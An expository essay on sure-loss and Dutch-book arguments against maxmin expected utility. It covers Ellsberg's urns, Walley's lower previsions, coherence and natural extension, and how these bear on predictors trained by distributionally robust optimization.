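# Sure-loss and Dutch-book arguments against maxmin expected utility, and what they mean for trained predictors

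## Bets, sets of probabilities and worst-case training

Maxmin expected utility is a rule for choosing between options when the probabilities are uncertain. Someone who follows it considers a set of possible probability distributions, calculates each option's expected value under every distribution, and ranks the options by their lowest expected values. Economists use the rule to explain why some people avoid bets with unknown odds. Machine-learning engineers use the same formula, with the sign reversed, to train a model to do well on the least favorable distribution in a set, not just on its training data.

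Critics of maxmin expected utility usually look for bets or trades that the chooser accepts individually but that together leave the chooser worse off whatever happens. Ambiguity theorists, who defend such choosers, reply that these arguments rest on assumptions a sensible person can reject. The dispute matters in practice because a trained model's probabilities can be used as prices, as bets or as inputs to somebody's later decision. If training has made those probabilities cautious, other people might be able to exploit that caution.

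Both sides talk about gambles, which are uncertain payoffs written as functions from states of the world to amounts of utility. A ticket that pays 1 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise is the gamble with value 1 in every rainy state and 0 in every dry one. Utility is a better unit than dollars for two reasons. First, a person may turn down a fair coin toss for $1,000 because losing the money would hurt more than winning it would help, which has nothing to do with unknown odds. Second, payoffs in utility add up state by state, so one can total a set of bets and see whether the sum is negative in every state. With real money this holds only roughly, and best for small stakes. Where the prizes are things like cash or holidays, theorists speak of an act f, a function from states to outcomes, and a utility function u turns it into the gamble u(f).

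### Ellsberg's two urns

One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Another holds 100 balls, each red or black, in an undisclosed ratio. Someone will draw a ball from each urn, and a correct bet on its color pays $100. Around 1960, Daniel Ellsberg, a strategic analyst at the RAND Corporation, asked colleagues which urn they would rather bet on. Moscati (2024) recounts in *Ellsberg 1961* that most of them preferred the known urn for a bet on red and also for a bet on black.

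No probabilities fit that answer. Let r be the probability a person gives to red in the known urn and p the probability they give to red in the unknown one. All four bets pay either $100 or nothing, so the better bet is the one more likely to win. Preferring the known urn for red then means r > p, but preferring it for black means 1 − r > 1 − p, or r < p. Changing the size of the prize or assuming a dislike of risk doesn't remove the contradiction, because the four bets still share the same two payoffs.

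The people Ellsberg asked had time to think, and they included some of the leading theorists of the day. Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu answered as probability theory requires, while Jacob Marschak and Norman Dalkey cheerfully did not. The common answer violates Leonard Savage's axioms, and Savage himself violated them when Ellsberg tested him. A minority preferred the unknown urn for both colors, which is also inconsistent with any single probability. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described such behavior as "deliberate and orderly". These responses don't establish whether the pattern is a mistake. Sure-loss arguments are appealing because a proof that the pattern makes people give up something for nothing might establish that it is.

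### The maxmin rule

Each of the four bets pays nothing at worst and $100 at best, so a person who looked only at the worst outcome would be indifferent between them. Pessimism can therefore explain the answer only if it is about the probabilities.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, supposed that a person facing the unknown urn has too little information to settle on one distribution. Such a person considers a set of them and judges each bet by its lowest expected utility over the set. The rule is then to choose the act f that attains

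max over f of min over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

where E_P is the expectation under the distribution P, and C is a closed, convex set of distributions (convex meaning that any average of two members is also a member). Such a set is a credal set. Optimization papers call it an ambiguity set, and statisticians call the rule Γ-maximin.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) proved that preferences take this form exactly when they satisfy five conditions, three of which are routine. The fourth, certainty-independence, requires that if a person prefers f to g, blending both with the same constant act, one that yields the same thing in every state, does not reverse the preference. Standard expected utility theory requires this for blends with any act, so certainty-independence is a weaker condition. The fifth, uncertainty aversion, requires that a blend of two equally ranked acts be at least as good as either.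 If the person is not indifferent among all acts, the preferences also determine the set C uniquely.

Suppose C contains every distribution that puts the probability of red in the unknown urn between 0.25 and 0.75, and let a ticket pay 1 unit of utility if the ball is red. The expected value of the ticket under P is P(red), so its lowest value is 0.25. A ticket on black has expected value 1 − P(red), and its lowest value is also 0.25, when P(red) is 0.75. Tickets on the known urn are worth 0.5 for either color, so the maxmin rule prefers them, which is Ellsberg's pattern. The example also shows how uncertainty aversion favors hedging. A person who tosses a fair coin to decide which color to back in the unknown urn has an expected payoff of 0.5 whichever ball is drawn, so the maxmin rule values this hedge twice as highly as either ticket on that urn.

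If the chooser issues the red ticket at a price x, they end up with x − 1 if the ball is red and x if it is black, and the lowest expected value of that is x − 0.75. So the chooser will pay at most 0.25 for the ticket, will issue one for no less than 0.75, and will do neither at prices in between. (The statistician Peter Walley built a theory on reading the two figures as a highest buying price and a lowest selling price.) The distribution that gives the lowest expected value assigns red a probability of 0.25 when the chooser buys and 0.75 when the chooser sells. No single pessimistic probability of red explains both prices, whereas a trained model usually outputs just one number.

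### Worst-case training

Ordinary training picks a model's parameters θ so that the average loss over the training examples is as small as possible, the loss being a number for how bad each prediction was. Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, explain the weakness of this. It assumes that later data will follow the same distribution as the training data, and in practice they often do not. Worst-case training replaces the single average with the largest expected loss over a credal set:

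min over θ of max over Q in C of E_Q[loss(θ)]

The states of the world are now labelled examples, and each Q is a distribution that future examples might follow. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) surveys the field of that name and traces it to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock a news vendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. The set C may hold every distribution with given moments, or every distribution within some distance of the observed data. If that distance is zero, C holds only the distribution of the observed data, and the problem reduces to ordinary training.

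Wang and colleagues use a set that is easy to compute by hand. Each of the N training examples starts with weight 1. The set contains every reweighting that keeps the total at N and gives no example a weight above 1/δ, where δ is a fraction chosen in advance. The inner maximum then puts weight 1/δ on the fraction δ of examples with the highest losses and zero on the rest. With four examples and δ = 0.5, a model with losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 1.3 averages 0.4, and a model with a loss of 0.5 on every example averages 0.5, so ordinary training selects the first model. Over the worst half of the examples for each model, the first averages 0.7 and the second still averages 0.5, so worst-case training selects the second.

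To see that this is the maxmin rule, let utility be minus the loss. For any fixed θ, the lowest expected utility over C is minus the highest expected loss over C. Therefore

max over θ of min over Q in C of E_Q[−loss(θ)] = −(min over θ of max over Q in C of E_Q[loss(θ)])

and the same θ solves both problems. Gilboa and Schmeidler remarked on the equivalence themselves, adding that it concerns minimax loss and not minimax regret, a different criterion that compares each option with the best one available in hindsight. Recent work moves between the two vocabularies without fuss. Kuhn and colleagues count maxmin expected utility among the theoretical underpinnings of their field, and Melo (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Rational Inattention*, takes a person who chooses by the worst prior in a set and solves that person's problem as a distributionally robust optimization.

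Worst-case training uses the same formula as maxmin expected utility, but with different inputs. Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the set C from a person's preferences over acts of every kind. In training, an engineer chooses C by hand (Wang and colleagues call the choice of weights subjective). The procedure compares only settings of θ, all judged by one fixed loss, and never compares two bets.

### Which part is the agent?

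The maxmin formula and the bets enter at different stages. The formula is used in the training objective, which ranks settings of θ and has no role after training ends. The trained function takes in measurements and returns a probability, say 0.4 for rain. A person or program then acts on that probability, perhaps by deciding whether to take an umbrella or by trading rain tickets. In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) makes a related distinction between a predictor, which is only a mathematical function, and a prediction method, which also includes selecting that function and deciding what to measure.

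Only the system that acts can accept a bet, so only that system can incur a loss, and its decision rule need not be maxmin. A robust predictor is a model that comes out of worst-case training and reports probabilities. If a robust predictor reports 0.4, a program that trades betting tickets can use 0.4 as its price for both buying and selling. The program then trades as if it had one precise probability, however the number was produced.

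Maxmin can also be applied after training. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, build a credal set for each new input and report the single forecast with the lowest worst-case expected loss over that set, counting loss only above a threshold. This is a maxmin choice among forecasts. Wang and colleagues instead train several networks with values of δ from 0.5 up to 1 and report, for each class, the lowest and highest probability that any of the networks assigns. A trading program that bought only at the bottom of such an interval and sold only at the top would resemble the maxmin chooser with the urn, so an argument against maxmin choosers would bear directly on it. Whether the argument also bears on the program that quotes 0.4 for both buying and selling is a separate question.

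### Scoring rules and calibration

The loss in training is often a proper scoring rule, a penalty for probability forecasts whose expected value is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability. It is strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher expected penalty. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 wanted a score that a dishonest weather forecaster could not game. Brier's score is (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. If the true probability is 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.21 and a forecast of 0.5 has one of 0.25. The extra penalty is always the squared distance between the forecast and the true probability. The other common choice is the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given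 to what happened. Minimizing it amounts to maximum likelihood estimation. A strictly proper score can be used to train a model as well as to grade it, since lowering the average score pulls the model's distribution toward that of the data. But the guarantee applies to the expected penalty under a single distribution. Worst-case training minimizes the largest expected penalty over many distributions, so the probabilities it yields may not match those of the data.

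Forecasts are calibrated if events given probability p happened in a fraction p of cases, so that it rained on 60% of the days given a 60% chance of rain. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, show why this is useful with a person who loses 0.1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 by getting caught in the rain without one. If the person knows the true probability of rain, the best policy is to carry the umbrella whenever that probability is at least 0.1. If they have only a calibrated forecast, the best policy is to apply the same threshold to the forecast. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) states the general result that acting on a calibrated forecast as if it were the true probability is optimal among policies that use only the forecast. Höltgen has a version for finite runs of decisions. If the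 forecasts add up to the number of events that occur within each group of events that carry the same utility, then total expected utility equals the total utility received. Calibrated forecasts need not be sharp. In a town where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who announces 50% every morning is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

### Four things that exploitation can mean

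Whether a chooser or a predictor is exploitable depends on which of four things the question is about.

A sure loss is a total payoff that is negative in every possible state. Someone who pays 0.6 for a ticket worth 1 if it rains, and another 0.6 for a ticket worth 1 if it does not, spends 1.2 and receives 1, losing 0.2 whether or not it rains. A Dutch book is a set of bets that are each acceptable to the agent but together give a sure loss.

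A money pump is a sequence of choices in which agents "give up, for no gain, what they could have kept for free" (Elga and Gustafsson 2026, *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*). Suppose a person holds ticket X, pays 0.01 to exchange it for ticket Y, hears some news, and pays another 0.01 to change back. Whatever the news was, the person now holds X and is 0.02 poorer. They may still make money overall, since X may pay more than 0.02 in every state, but they could have had X and kept the 0.02. A pump needs someone who chooses more than once, so a single list of prices is not enough to show that one exists.

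An agent that forgoes a sure gain loses no money. If the maxmin chooser in the urn example is offered a red ticket at 0.4 and then, as a separate decision, a black ticket at 0.4, it values each at only 0.25. It declines both, although the pair would have cost 0.8 and paid 1 for certain. When the two tickets are offered as a package, their lowest expected value is 1, and the same chooser buys them. Much therefore depends here on whether the chooser considers the offers one by one or together.

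The last sense is an expected loss to a better-informed trader, which is a loss on average but not in every state. If a program sells rain tickets at 0.4 in a place where it rains on 60% of such days, a trader who knows this gains 0.2 a ticket on average, while losing 0.4 on every dry day. In their survey, Gopalan and Hu define the expected calibration error as the average gap between a forecast and how often the event follows that forecast. They prove that it equals a quantity that can be read as the best average profit of a trader who knows these frequencies and may buy or sell up to one ticket at the forecast price. That trader makes no average profit if the forecasts are calibrated, but a trader who knows more than the forecast reveals still can. Suppose that in the town with the daily 50% forecast, the true chance of rain is 90% on half the days and 10% on the others. Someone who can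 tell the days apart gains 0.4 a ticket on average, even though the forecaster is perfectly calibrated.

The earlier examples show that these can occur separately. The program that quotes 0.4 for rain, and so 0.6 for no rain, has prices that add up to 1, so no combination of its tickets guarantees anyone a profit, but it still loses steadily to the informed trader. The maxmin chooser who turned down the red and black tickets lost nothing, but passed up a certain gain of 0.2.

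## Walley's test for sure loss

In 1931 Bruno de Finetti proved, for any list of events, exactly which two-sided prices are safe from a Dutch book. His theorem applies to the program that trades rain tickets at 0.4 in both directions, but not to the maxmin chooser with the urn, whose buying and selling prices differ. Peter Walley's test, from his 1991 book, covers one-sided prices.

### De Finetti's theorem

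Suppose an agent names a price p_j for a ticket on each of several events E_1, …, E_n, where a ticket on E_j pays 1 if E_j happens and nothing if it doesn't. A trader then chooses a stake s_j for each event. If the stake is positive, the agent has to buy that many tickets, and if it is negative, the agent has to sell them. In any given state the agent's total gain is

G = s_1(I_1 − p_1) + … + s_n(I_n − p_n)

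where I_j is 1 if E_j happens in that state and 0 otherwise. The trader has a Dutch book if some choice of stakes makes G negative in every state. As Mundici (2021) explains in *De Finetti for Mathematics Undergraduates*, de Finetti proved that no such choice exists exactly when the prices extend to a probability, which means that some probability distribution over the states gives every E_j the probability p_j.

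One half of the proof assumes that a distribution P gives every E_j the probability p_j. Each I_j − p_j then has an expected value of zero under P, and so does G. If G were negative in every state, its expected value would be negative too, so there is no Dutch book.

For the other half, take two events, rain with a price of p and no rain with a price of q, both between 0 and 1. These prices extend to a probability only if p + q = 1. If p + q is more than 1, the trader sells the agent one ticket of each kind, and the agent pays p + q and gets back 1. If p + q is less than 1, the trader buys one of each, and the agent receives p + q and owes 1. In both cases the agent loses the difference between p + q and 1, whether or not it rains. With more events the trader may need a more complex combination of tickets, and the general proof uses a geometric result that comes up again below.

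De Finetti also worked out what happens when the agent has priced some events and then considers another. If the existing prices are safe, the probabilities still possible for the new event form a closed interval. *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability* (Walley, 1999) gives an example that shows how wide the interval can be. Someone tosses a coin twice so that heads has probability 0.5 each time, but the tosses may be connected in any way. For instance, the person might place the coin the second time to match the first result, or to differ from it. The probability of two heads can then be anything from 0 to 0.5, and any price in that range for a ticket on two heads is safe. De Finetti's agent still has to pick one price in the range and take either side of the bet at that price.

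### The premise that Walley drops

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, the premise is that if you are unwilling to buy a bet at some price, you must be happy to sell it at that price. C. A. B. Smith questioned this in 1961, P. M. Williams weakened it in 1975, and Walley built a theory of statistical inference without it. Markets don't usually work this way either. Halpern (2018) points out in *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty* that bid and ask prices on the stock market need not be equal.

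The usual motive for dropping the premise is ignorance. De Cooman and Miranda (2008), in *Symmetry of models versus models of symmetry*, compare a coin you know to be fair with a coin you know nothing about. One bet wins a euro on heads and loses a euro on tails, and another does the reverse. You are indifferent between the two bets on the fair coin, but on the unknown coin you have no reason to prefer either, which De Cooman and Miranda regard as indecision rather than indifference. A single probability cannot express the difference, since treating heads and tails alike means assigning each a probability of 0.5 for either coin.

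Halpern adds an example from the philosopher Henry Kyburg. If heads has probability 0.5 and the tosses are independent, the probability that a million tosses give between 498,000 and 502,000 heads is greater than 0.999. Someone who has no idea of the coin's bias shouldn't be that sure of anything about it. A Bayesian can reply that the tosses are not independent for someone who doesn't know the bias, because each result is evidence about the next. So the example is a good argument against combining 0.5 with independence, but 0.5 could still be a reasonable price for a bet on the first toss.

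Seamus Bradley (2012), in *Dutch Book Arguments and Imprecise Probabilities*, attacks de Finetti's premise. Bradley takes from Halpern four conditions on preferences among bets that together force an agent's prices to be probabilities. Three of them seem harmless. The agent should like one set of bets at least as much as another if the first pays at least as much in every state. Preferences should be transitive. And if each bet in one list is at least as good as the corresponding bet in another, the whole first list should be at least as good as the whole second list. The fourth condition, Complementarity, restates de Finetti's premise. It requires the agent to rank buying a ticket on any event, at any price, against selling it, and so to be ready to take at least one side.

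Bradley's example is an urn with 100 marbles, of which 30 are red and the rest are yellow or blue in an unknown proportion. A very cautious agent would pay up to 0.3 for a ticket on red but nothing for a ticket on yellow or blue, since there may be no yellow marbles or no blue ones. Bradley doesn't recommend being this cautious, but uses the extreme case because it is easy to follow. By Complementarity, an agent who refuses to buy a ticket at a given price has to sell one at that price, so this agent has to sell yellow and blue tickets at 0.1 each and a red ticket at 0.4. The agent collects 0.6 for the three tickets and owes 1 whichever marble is drawn, a sure loss of 0.4.

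Bradley takes this to show that the problem is Complementarity, which is too strong, rather than the agent's caution. A person can decline to bet on yellow for two reasons. The evidence may count against yellow, in which case it makes sense to sell yellow tickets cheaply. Or there may be very little evidence either way, and then low confidence in yellow doesn't imply high confidence in not-yellow. Bradley, following the philosopher James Joyce, describes this as the difference between the balance of evidence and its weight. An agent who lacks evidence can reasonably refuse both sides of the bet, and then nobody can make a Dutch book against them.

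One reply is that an agent forced to take one side of every bet would have to obey the probability axioms or lose money. Bradley accepts this but doubts that forced bets reveal much about belief. If the only prices available were 0 and 1, a forced agent could avoid a Dutch book only by treating every event as certainly true or certainly false, and nobody would conclude that the agent had those beliefs. That seems right about belief, but anyone whose job is to take either side of a bet at one price must still obey the axioms or lose money. The program that trades rain tickets at 0.4 in both directions was designed to satisfy Complementarity, so de Finetti's theorem applies to it in full.

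### Highest buying prices

Walley gives the agent two prices for each gamble f. The lower prevision P̲(f) is the highest price at which the agent will buy f, and the upper prevision P̄(f) is the lowest price at which the agent will sell it. Strictly speaking, the agent will pay any amount below P̲(f) but may or may not pay P̲(f) itself. Selling f for x has the same effect as buying −f for −x, so P̄(f) = −P̲(−f), and a theory of buying prices also covers selling prices. When f is a ticket that pays 1 if an event happens, P̲(f) is the event's lower probability.

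De Finetti could start from events because, under a single probability, the prices of tickets on events fix the price of every other gamble. One-sided prices on events don't always do this. Walley's example is a football match that the home team may win, draw or lose. A fan judges that a win is no more likely than not, that a win is at least as likely as a draw, and that a draw is at least as likely as a loss. The distributions that fit these judgments give a win a probability between 1/3 and 1/2, a draw between 1/4 and 1/2 and a loss between 0 and 1/3. A gamble that pays 1 for a win, −1 for a draw and 0 for a loss has a lowest expected value of 0, since a win is at least as likely as a draw. But if we keep only the three intervals, a win could have probability 1/3 and a draw 1/2, and the lowest expected value drops to −1/6. Walley's theory lets the agent price gambles directly because the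 intervals omit the judgment that a win is at least as likely as a draw.

An agent's buying prices avoid sure loss if, for every finite list of gambles f_1, …, f_n that the agent has priced,

sup over states ω of Σ [f_i(ω) − P̲(f_i)] ≥ 0

The sum is the agent's net gain from buying the whole list, and "sup" stands for its largest value across the states (or, with infinitely many states, the least upper bound of its values). If this value is negative, the agent loses at least some fixed positive amount in every state. The agent may refuse to pay exactly P̲(f_i), but the trader can lower each price slightly and still leave the agent with a sure loss.

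The same gamble may appear several times in the list, and some sure losses require this repetition. Suppose an agent will pay 0.6 for a ticket worth 1 if it rains, and 0.25 for a ticket worth 0.5 if it doesn't. Buying one of each costs 0.85 and leaves the agent 0.15 better off if it rains. Buying one rain ticket and two of the others costs 1.1 and returns 1 whether or not it rains, a sure loss of 0.1. Walley's definition allows any non-negative amount of each gamble, including fractions, but De Cooman and Miranda note that allowing only whole numbers gives an equivalent condition.

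The test assumes, as Miranda does in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, that an agent who accepts several transactions will also accept their sum. This is easy to defend when payoffs are in utility. Miranda's running example uses money, so the contestant in its television game has already won 50,000 euros, which makes the further prizes count as small.

### The envelope theorem

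Checking every list of gambles, with every possible repetition, sounds hopeless. The envelope theorem replaces this infinite task with a search for a single probability distribution: buying prices avoid sure loss exactly when some distribution P satisfies

E_P[f] ≥ P̲(f) for every gamble f that the agent has priced

The credal set of the agent's prices is the set of probability distributions under which every gamble the agent buys has an expected value at least as high as its price. This set is closed and convex, and the prices avoid sure loss exactly when it is not empty.

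If such a P exists, the proof is the same as for de Finetti. Each f_i − P̲(f_i) has an expected value of at least zero under P, so any sum of them does too. The sum therefore can't be negative in every state.

For the converse, suppose there are finitely many states and the agent has priced finitely many gambles. Each gamble is a point in a space with one coordinate for each state. The agent may take on the net gains f_i − P̲(f_i) in any non-negative amounts, and the resulting combinations form a cone with its tip at the origin. A sure loss is a point whose coordinates are all negative. If the cone contains no such point, then a flat surface through the origin separates the cone from the region of sure losses. This surface gives each state a weight such that the weighted sum of coordinates is at least zero throughout the cone and at most zero throughout the region of sure losses. No state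 can have a negative weight, because a sure loss that was huge in that state and tiny in the others would then have a positive weighted sum. Dividing the weights by their total turns them into probabilities, under which every f_i has an expected value of at least P̲(f_i).

The same argument completes the proof of de Finetti's theorem. In that setting the trader can reverse any bet, so the cone contains the opposite of each of its points. A weighted sum that is never negative on such a set must be zero everywhere on it, so the inequalities become equations and the expected payoff of each gamble must equal its price. If there are only buying prices, each expected payoff only has to be at least the price, and usually many distributions satisfy this.

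Suppose an agent's buying prices are 0.6 for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains and 0.5 for a ticket that pays 1 if it doesn't. Buying both tickets costs 1.1 and returns 1, a sure loss of 0.1. The theorem gives the same result without using bets. Any distribution in the credal set would have to assign at least 0.6 to rain and at least 0.5 to no rain. The set is empty because these probabilities would add up to at least 1.1, and they must add up to 1.

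### Coherence and natural extension

Prices can avoid sure loss and still be inconsistent with each other. Let A and B be events that cannot both happen, and suppose an agent's lower probabilities are 0.2 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.4 for "A or B". A distribution that gives A and B a probability of 0.3 each meets or exceeds all three, so there is no sure loss. But the agent will pay 0.2 for a ticket on A and 0.3 for a ticket on B, and since at most one of them can pay, the two together are equivalent to a ticket on "A or B". The agent will therefore pay 0.5 for the pair, even though the most it will pay for the equivalent single ticket is 0.4.

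Walley's stronger condition, coherence, rules this out. Buying prices are coherent if no combination of other acceptable purchases implies a higher price for a gamble than the one the agent gave. In symbols, for any whole number m ≥ 0 and any priced gambles f_0, f_1, …, f_n, repetitions allowed,

sup over states ω of { Σ [f_i(ω) − P̲(f_i)] − m[f_0(ω) − P̲(f_0)] } ≥ 0

With m = 0 this is the condition for avoiding sure loss. In the example, let f_1 and f_2 be the tickets on A and B, let f_0 be the ticket on "A or B", and set m = 1. The tickets cancel in every state, leaving −0.2 − 0.3 + 0.4 = −0.1. Nobody can use this to make the agent lose money, because the agent would have to sell "A or B" at 0.4, and it has only named a price for buying. But its prices are inconsistent, since being willing to buy A at 0.2 and B at 0.3 implies being willing to buy "A or B" at 0.5.

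According to *Convex Imprecise Previsions*, avoiding sure loss concerns only bets in favor of the gambles, whereas coherence also considers bets against at most one of them. An agent that quotes a single price for both buying and selling is exposed to any mixture of bets for and against. Miranda gives an example with four gambles, all priced at 0, where the prices are coherent both as buying prices and as selling prices. Yet an agent that buys the first two gambles and sells the other two loses 1 in every state. So an agent that buys and sells at the same price can't rule out a sure loss by checking its purchases and sales separately.

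By the coherence version of the envelope theorem, prices are coherent exactly when each P̲(f) equals the lowest expected value of f over the credal set. A maxmin chooser's buying prices are lowest expected values over a credal set by definition, so they are coherent.

Natural extension corrects prices that avoid sure loss but aren't coherent. It gives each gamble the highest price that the agent's existing commitments imply, which is also the gamble's lowest expected value over the credal set. The price of "A or B" rises from 0.4 to 0.5, because every distribution in the set gives A a probability of at least 0.2 and B a probability of at least 0.3. The prices of A and B don't change.

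Natural extension also gives prices for gambles that the agent has never considered. Miranda's contestant draws a ball from an urn. One prize pays 10 for green, 5 for red and 0 for black, in thousands of euros, and the contestant will pay 5 for it. Another pays 0 for green, 5 for red and 9 for black, and the contestant will pay 4 for it. The host then offers a third prize that pays 2 for green, 3 for red and 4 for black. Its worst payoff is 2, so it is worth at least 2, but the earlier prices imply more. Buying a fifth of the second prize at the agreed rate changes the contestant's wealth by −0.8, 0.2 or 1, depending on the color. Buying the third prize for 2.8 changes it by −0.8, 0.2 or 1.2, which is at least as good for every color. A contestant who accepts the first of these trades should also accept the second, so the third prize is worth at least 2.8. The earlier prices don't imply a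 higher value, because the credal set includes a distribution with probability 0.2 on green and 0.8 on red, under which the third prize is worth exactly 2.8.

De Cooman and Miranda compare natural extension to deducing the consequences of a set of statements in logic. Just as a contradiction implies every statement in classical logic, natural extension assigns every gamble an infinite price if an agent's prices allow a sure loss. The agent who pays 0.6 for rain and 0.5 for no rain has agreed to lose 0.1 for certain, and to lose 100 by repeating the transaction 1,000 times. Paying 100 for a worthless ticket is no worse, so on Miranda's assumptions the agent should be willing to do it.

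### Running the test on a computer

For a finite list of gambles and finitely many states, checking for a sure loss is a linear program, meaning a problem of minimizing or maximizing a linear quantity under linear constraints. Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado, in *Improved linear programming methods for checking avoiding sure loss*, study how best to solve it. In the notation used here, the unknowns are an amount λ_i ≥ 0 of each gamble and a number α, and the program is

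minimize α subject to Σ λ_i [f_i(ω) − P̲(f_i)] ≤ α for every state ω

The number α is a ceiling on what the agent can gain in any state. Buying nothing makes α = 0 possible, so the minimum is never above zero. If it is exactly zero, the prices avoid sure loss. If any purchases push α below zero, then buying twice as much pushes it twice as far below, and there is no minimum at all. A solver can therefore stop as soon as it reaches a negative value. (To get a finite number out of such a program, *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) caps the total stake and uses the guaranteed profit as a measure of incoherence.)

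Every linear program has a dual, with one unknown for each constraint of the original. Here the dual has one unknown p(ω) for each state, and its constraints require these numbers to be non-negative, add up to 1 and give every f_i an expected value of at least P̲(f_i). Solving the dual therefore means finding a member of the credal set. Such a member exists exactly when the original program has a minimum of zero, which is another form of the envelope theorem.

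For the agent with prices of 0.6 and 0.5, the net gains on a rainy and a dry day are 0.4 and −0.6 for the rain ticket, and −0.5 and 0.5 for the other ticket. With λ_1 = λ_2 = 1 the total is −0.1 in both states, so the solver has found a sure loss and can stop. The dual has no solution, because it requires a probability of rain that is at least 0.6 and at most 0.5. For the prices of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 the dual does have a solution, for instance a probability of 0.3 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.4 for neither. The test therefore produces either a set of purchases that loses money in every state or a distribution under which no purchase has an expected loss, and both can be checked by hand.

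In simulations with randomly generated gambles, Nakharutai and colleagues found no tangible difference between solution methods on small problems. On large ones, their improved version of a standard technique, the primal-dual method, ran at least three times as fast as the alternatives. The number of states is a more basic difficulty. Each state adds a constraint, and n logically unrelated events produce 2^n states, so 30 such events give more than a billion. But if there is a state in which none of the purchases loses money, a distribution that puts all its probability on that state immediately shows that there is no sure loss.

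### Prices that pass

An agent can pass Walley's test by hardly trading at all. Suppose the agent will pay at most a gamble's lowest possible payoff to buy it and will accept no less than its highest to sell it. Then the agent will pay nothing for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, and wants 1 to sell one. The credal set contains every distribution, and the prices are coherent. De Cooman and Miranda consider this the right model for complete ignorance, but an agent who had watched the weather for twenty years could quote the same prices and also pass. Avoiding sure loss is a weaker condition than coherence. An agent who would not pay even 0.5 for a certain payoff of 1 avoids sure loss, but its prices are not coherent.

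Miranda reports that Walley recognized the problem. Coherence is necessary for reasonable prices but may be too weak to be sufficient. One can add requirements, such as symmetry or independence, where the situation justifies them. Miranda also separates internal rationality, which includes coherence and concerns whether an agent's prices are consistent with each other, from external rationality, which concerns whether they fit the evidence.

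An agent with a narrow spread between its buying and selling prices can pass the test and still lose more money than one with a wider spread. Suppose it rains on 60% of days and an agent buys rain tickets at 0.7 and sells them at 0.8. These prices are coherent, since any probability of rain between 0.7 and 0.8 supports them, but a trader who sells the agent a ticket every day gains 0.1 a day on average. If the agent had bought at 0.5 and sold at 0.8, the true frequency would have fallen between the two prices, and a trader who knew only that frequency could not have made an average profit by buying or selling. More generally, if the true distribution belongs to the credal set, every gamble is worth on average at least what the agent pays for it. Whether it does belong depends on the weather and can't be calculated from the prices alone.

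Prices based on data can still be consistent but inaccurate. Martin (2025), in *Possibilistic inferential models*, discusses a theorem by Balch and colleagues about methods that turn data into a probability distribution over an unknown continuous quantity. For any such method, and any confidence level and frequency below 100%, there are false hypotheses that the method gives more than that confidence at least that often. Some of these hypotheses are contrived. If the quantity is 3, then "the quantity is not within a millionth of 3" is false, but almost any spread-out distribution will give it a probability close to 1. Martin says the problem also affects hypotheses that look innocuous, and takes it as a reason to use imprecise probabilities in statistics. The distributions in the theorem are all ordinary probabilities, so an agent who used one to set prices would pass both de Finetti's test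 and Walley's.

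## Why a maxmin chooser with fixed beliefs cannot be Dutch-booked

Walley's test applies to a list of prices, but a maxmin chooser need not announce any and more often just responds to offers as they come. The chooser can value each offer on its own or by how it would change the value of everything they already hold. The two methods sometimes give opposite answers, but neither can lead to a sure loss as long as the chooser's beliefs stay the same.

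### Valuing each bet on its own

Suppose a chooser accepts a gamble only if its lower expectation is above zero, which means the maxmin rule ranks it above doing nothing. Teddy Seidenfeld proved in a 2004 paper (Result 2.2) that no finite set of such gambles can add up to a sure loss.

Every gamble the chooser accepts has a positive expected value under every distribution in the credal set. The total of these gambles therefore does too, so it must be positive in at least one state.

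The chooser with the unknown urn, for example, puts the probability of red between 0.25 and 0.75. A bookmaker is certain to lose money by selling this chooser a red ticket and a black one, or by buying one of each from the chooser. When selling, the bookmaker collects at most 0.5 and has to pay out 1. When buying, the bookmaker pays at least 1.5 and gets back 1.

The proof doesn't require the credal set to contain the true distribution, so the chooser can still lose on average to a better-informed trader.

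### Valuing everything one holds

Someone who values each bet on its own will miss some good hedges. Suppose the chooser owns a red ticket, with a lower expectation of 0.25, and can buy a black ticket for 0.6. On its own, the purchase has a lower expectation of 0.25 − 0.6 = −0.35. But the two tickets together pay 1 whichever ball is drawn, leaving the chooser with a certain 0.4 after paying 0.6. That is better than 0.25, so a chooser who values whole holdings buys the black ticket. Seidenfeld's result doesn't cover this purchase, because the maxmin rule ranks the purchase by itself below doing nothing.

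A different argument does cover it. Let h_0 be what the chooser holds at the start and h_k what they hold after k trades, and write L(h) for the lower expectation of a holding h. The chooser accepts a trade only if it raises this value, so

L(h_0) < L(h_1) < … < L(h_n)

If the final holding h_n were worse than the first holding h_0 in every state, it would have a lower expected value under every distribution in the credal set, including the one under which h_0 does worst. L(h_n) would then be less than L(h_0), which contradicts the line above. This holds even for a myopic chooser, who treats each trade as the last.

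The argument also covers people who mix the two methods. For any holding h and gamble g, L(h + g) is at least L(h) + L(g), because the worst distribution for h may differ from the worst one for g, while L(h + g) applies a single distribution to both. A gamble with a positive lower expectation therefore raises the value of any holding the chooser adds it to.

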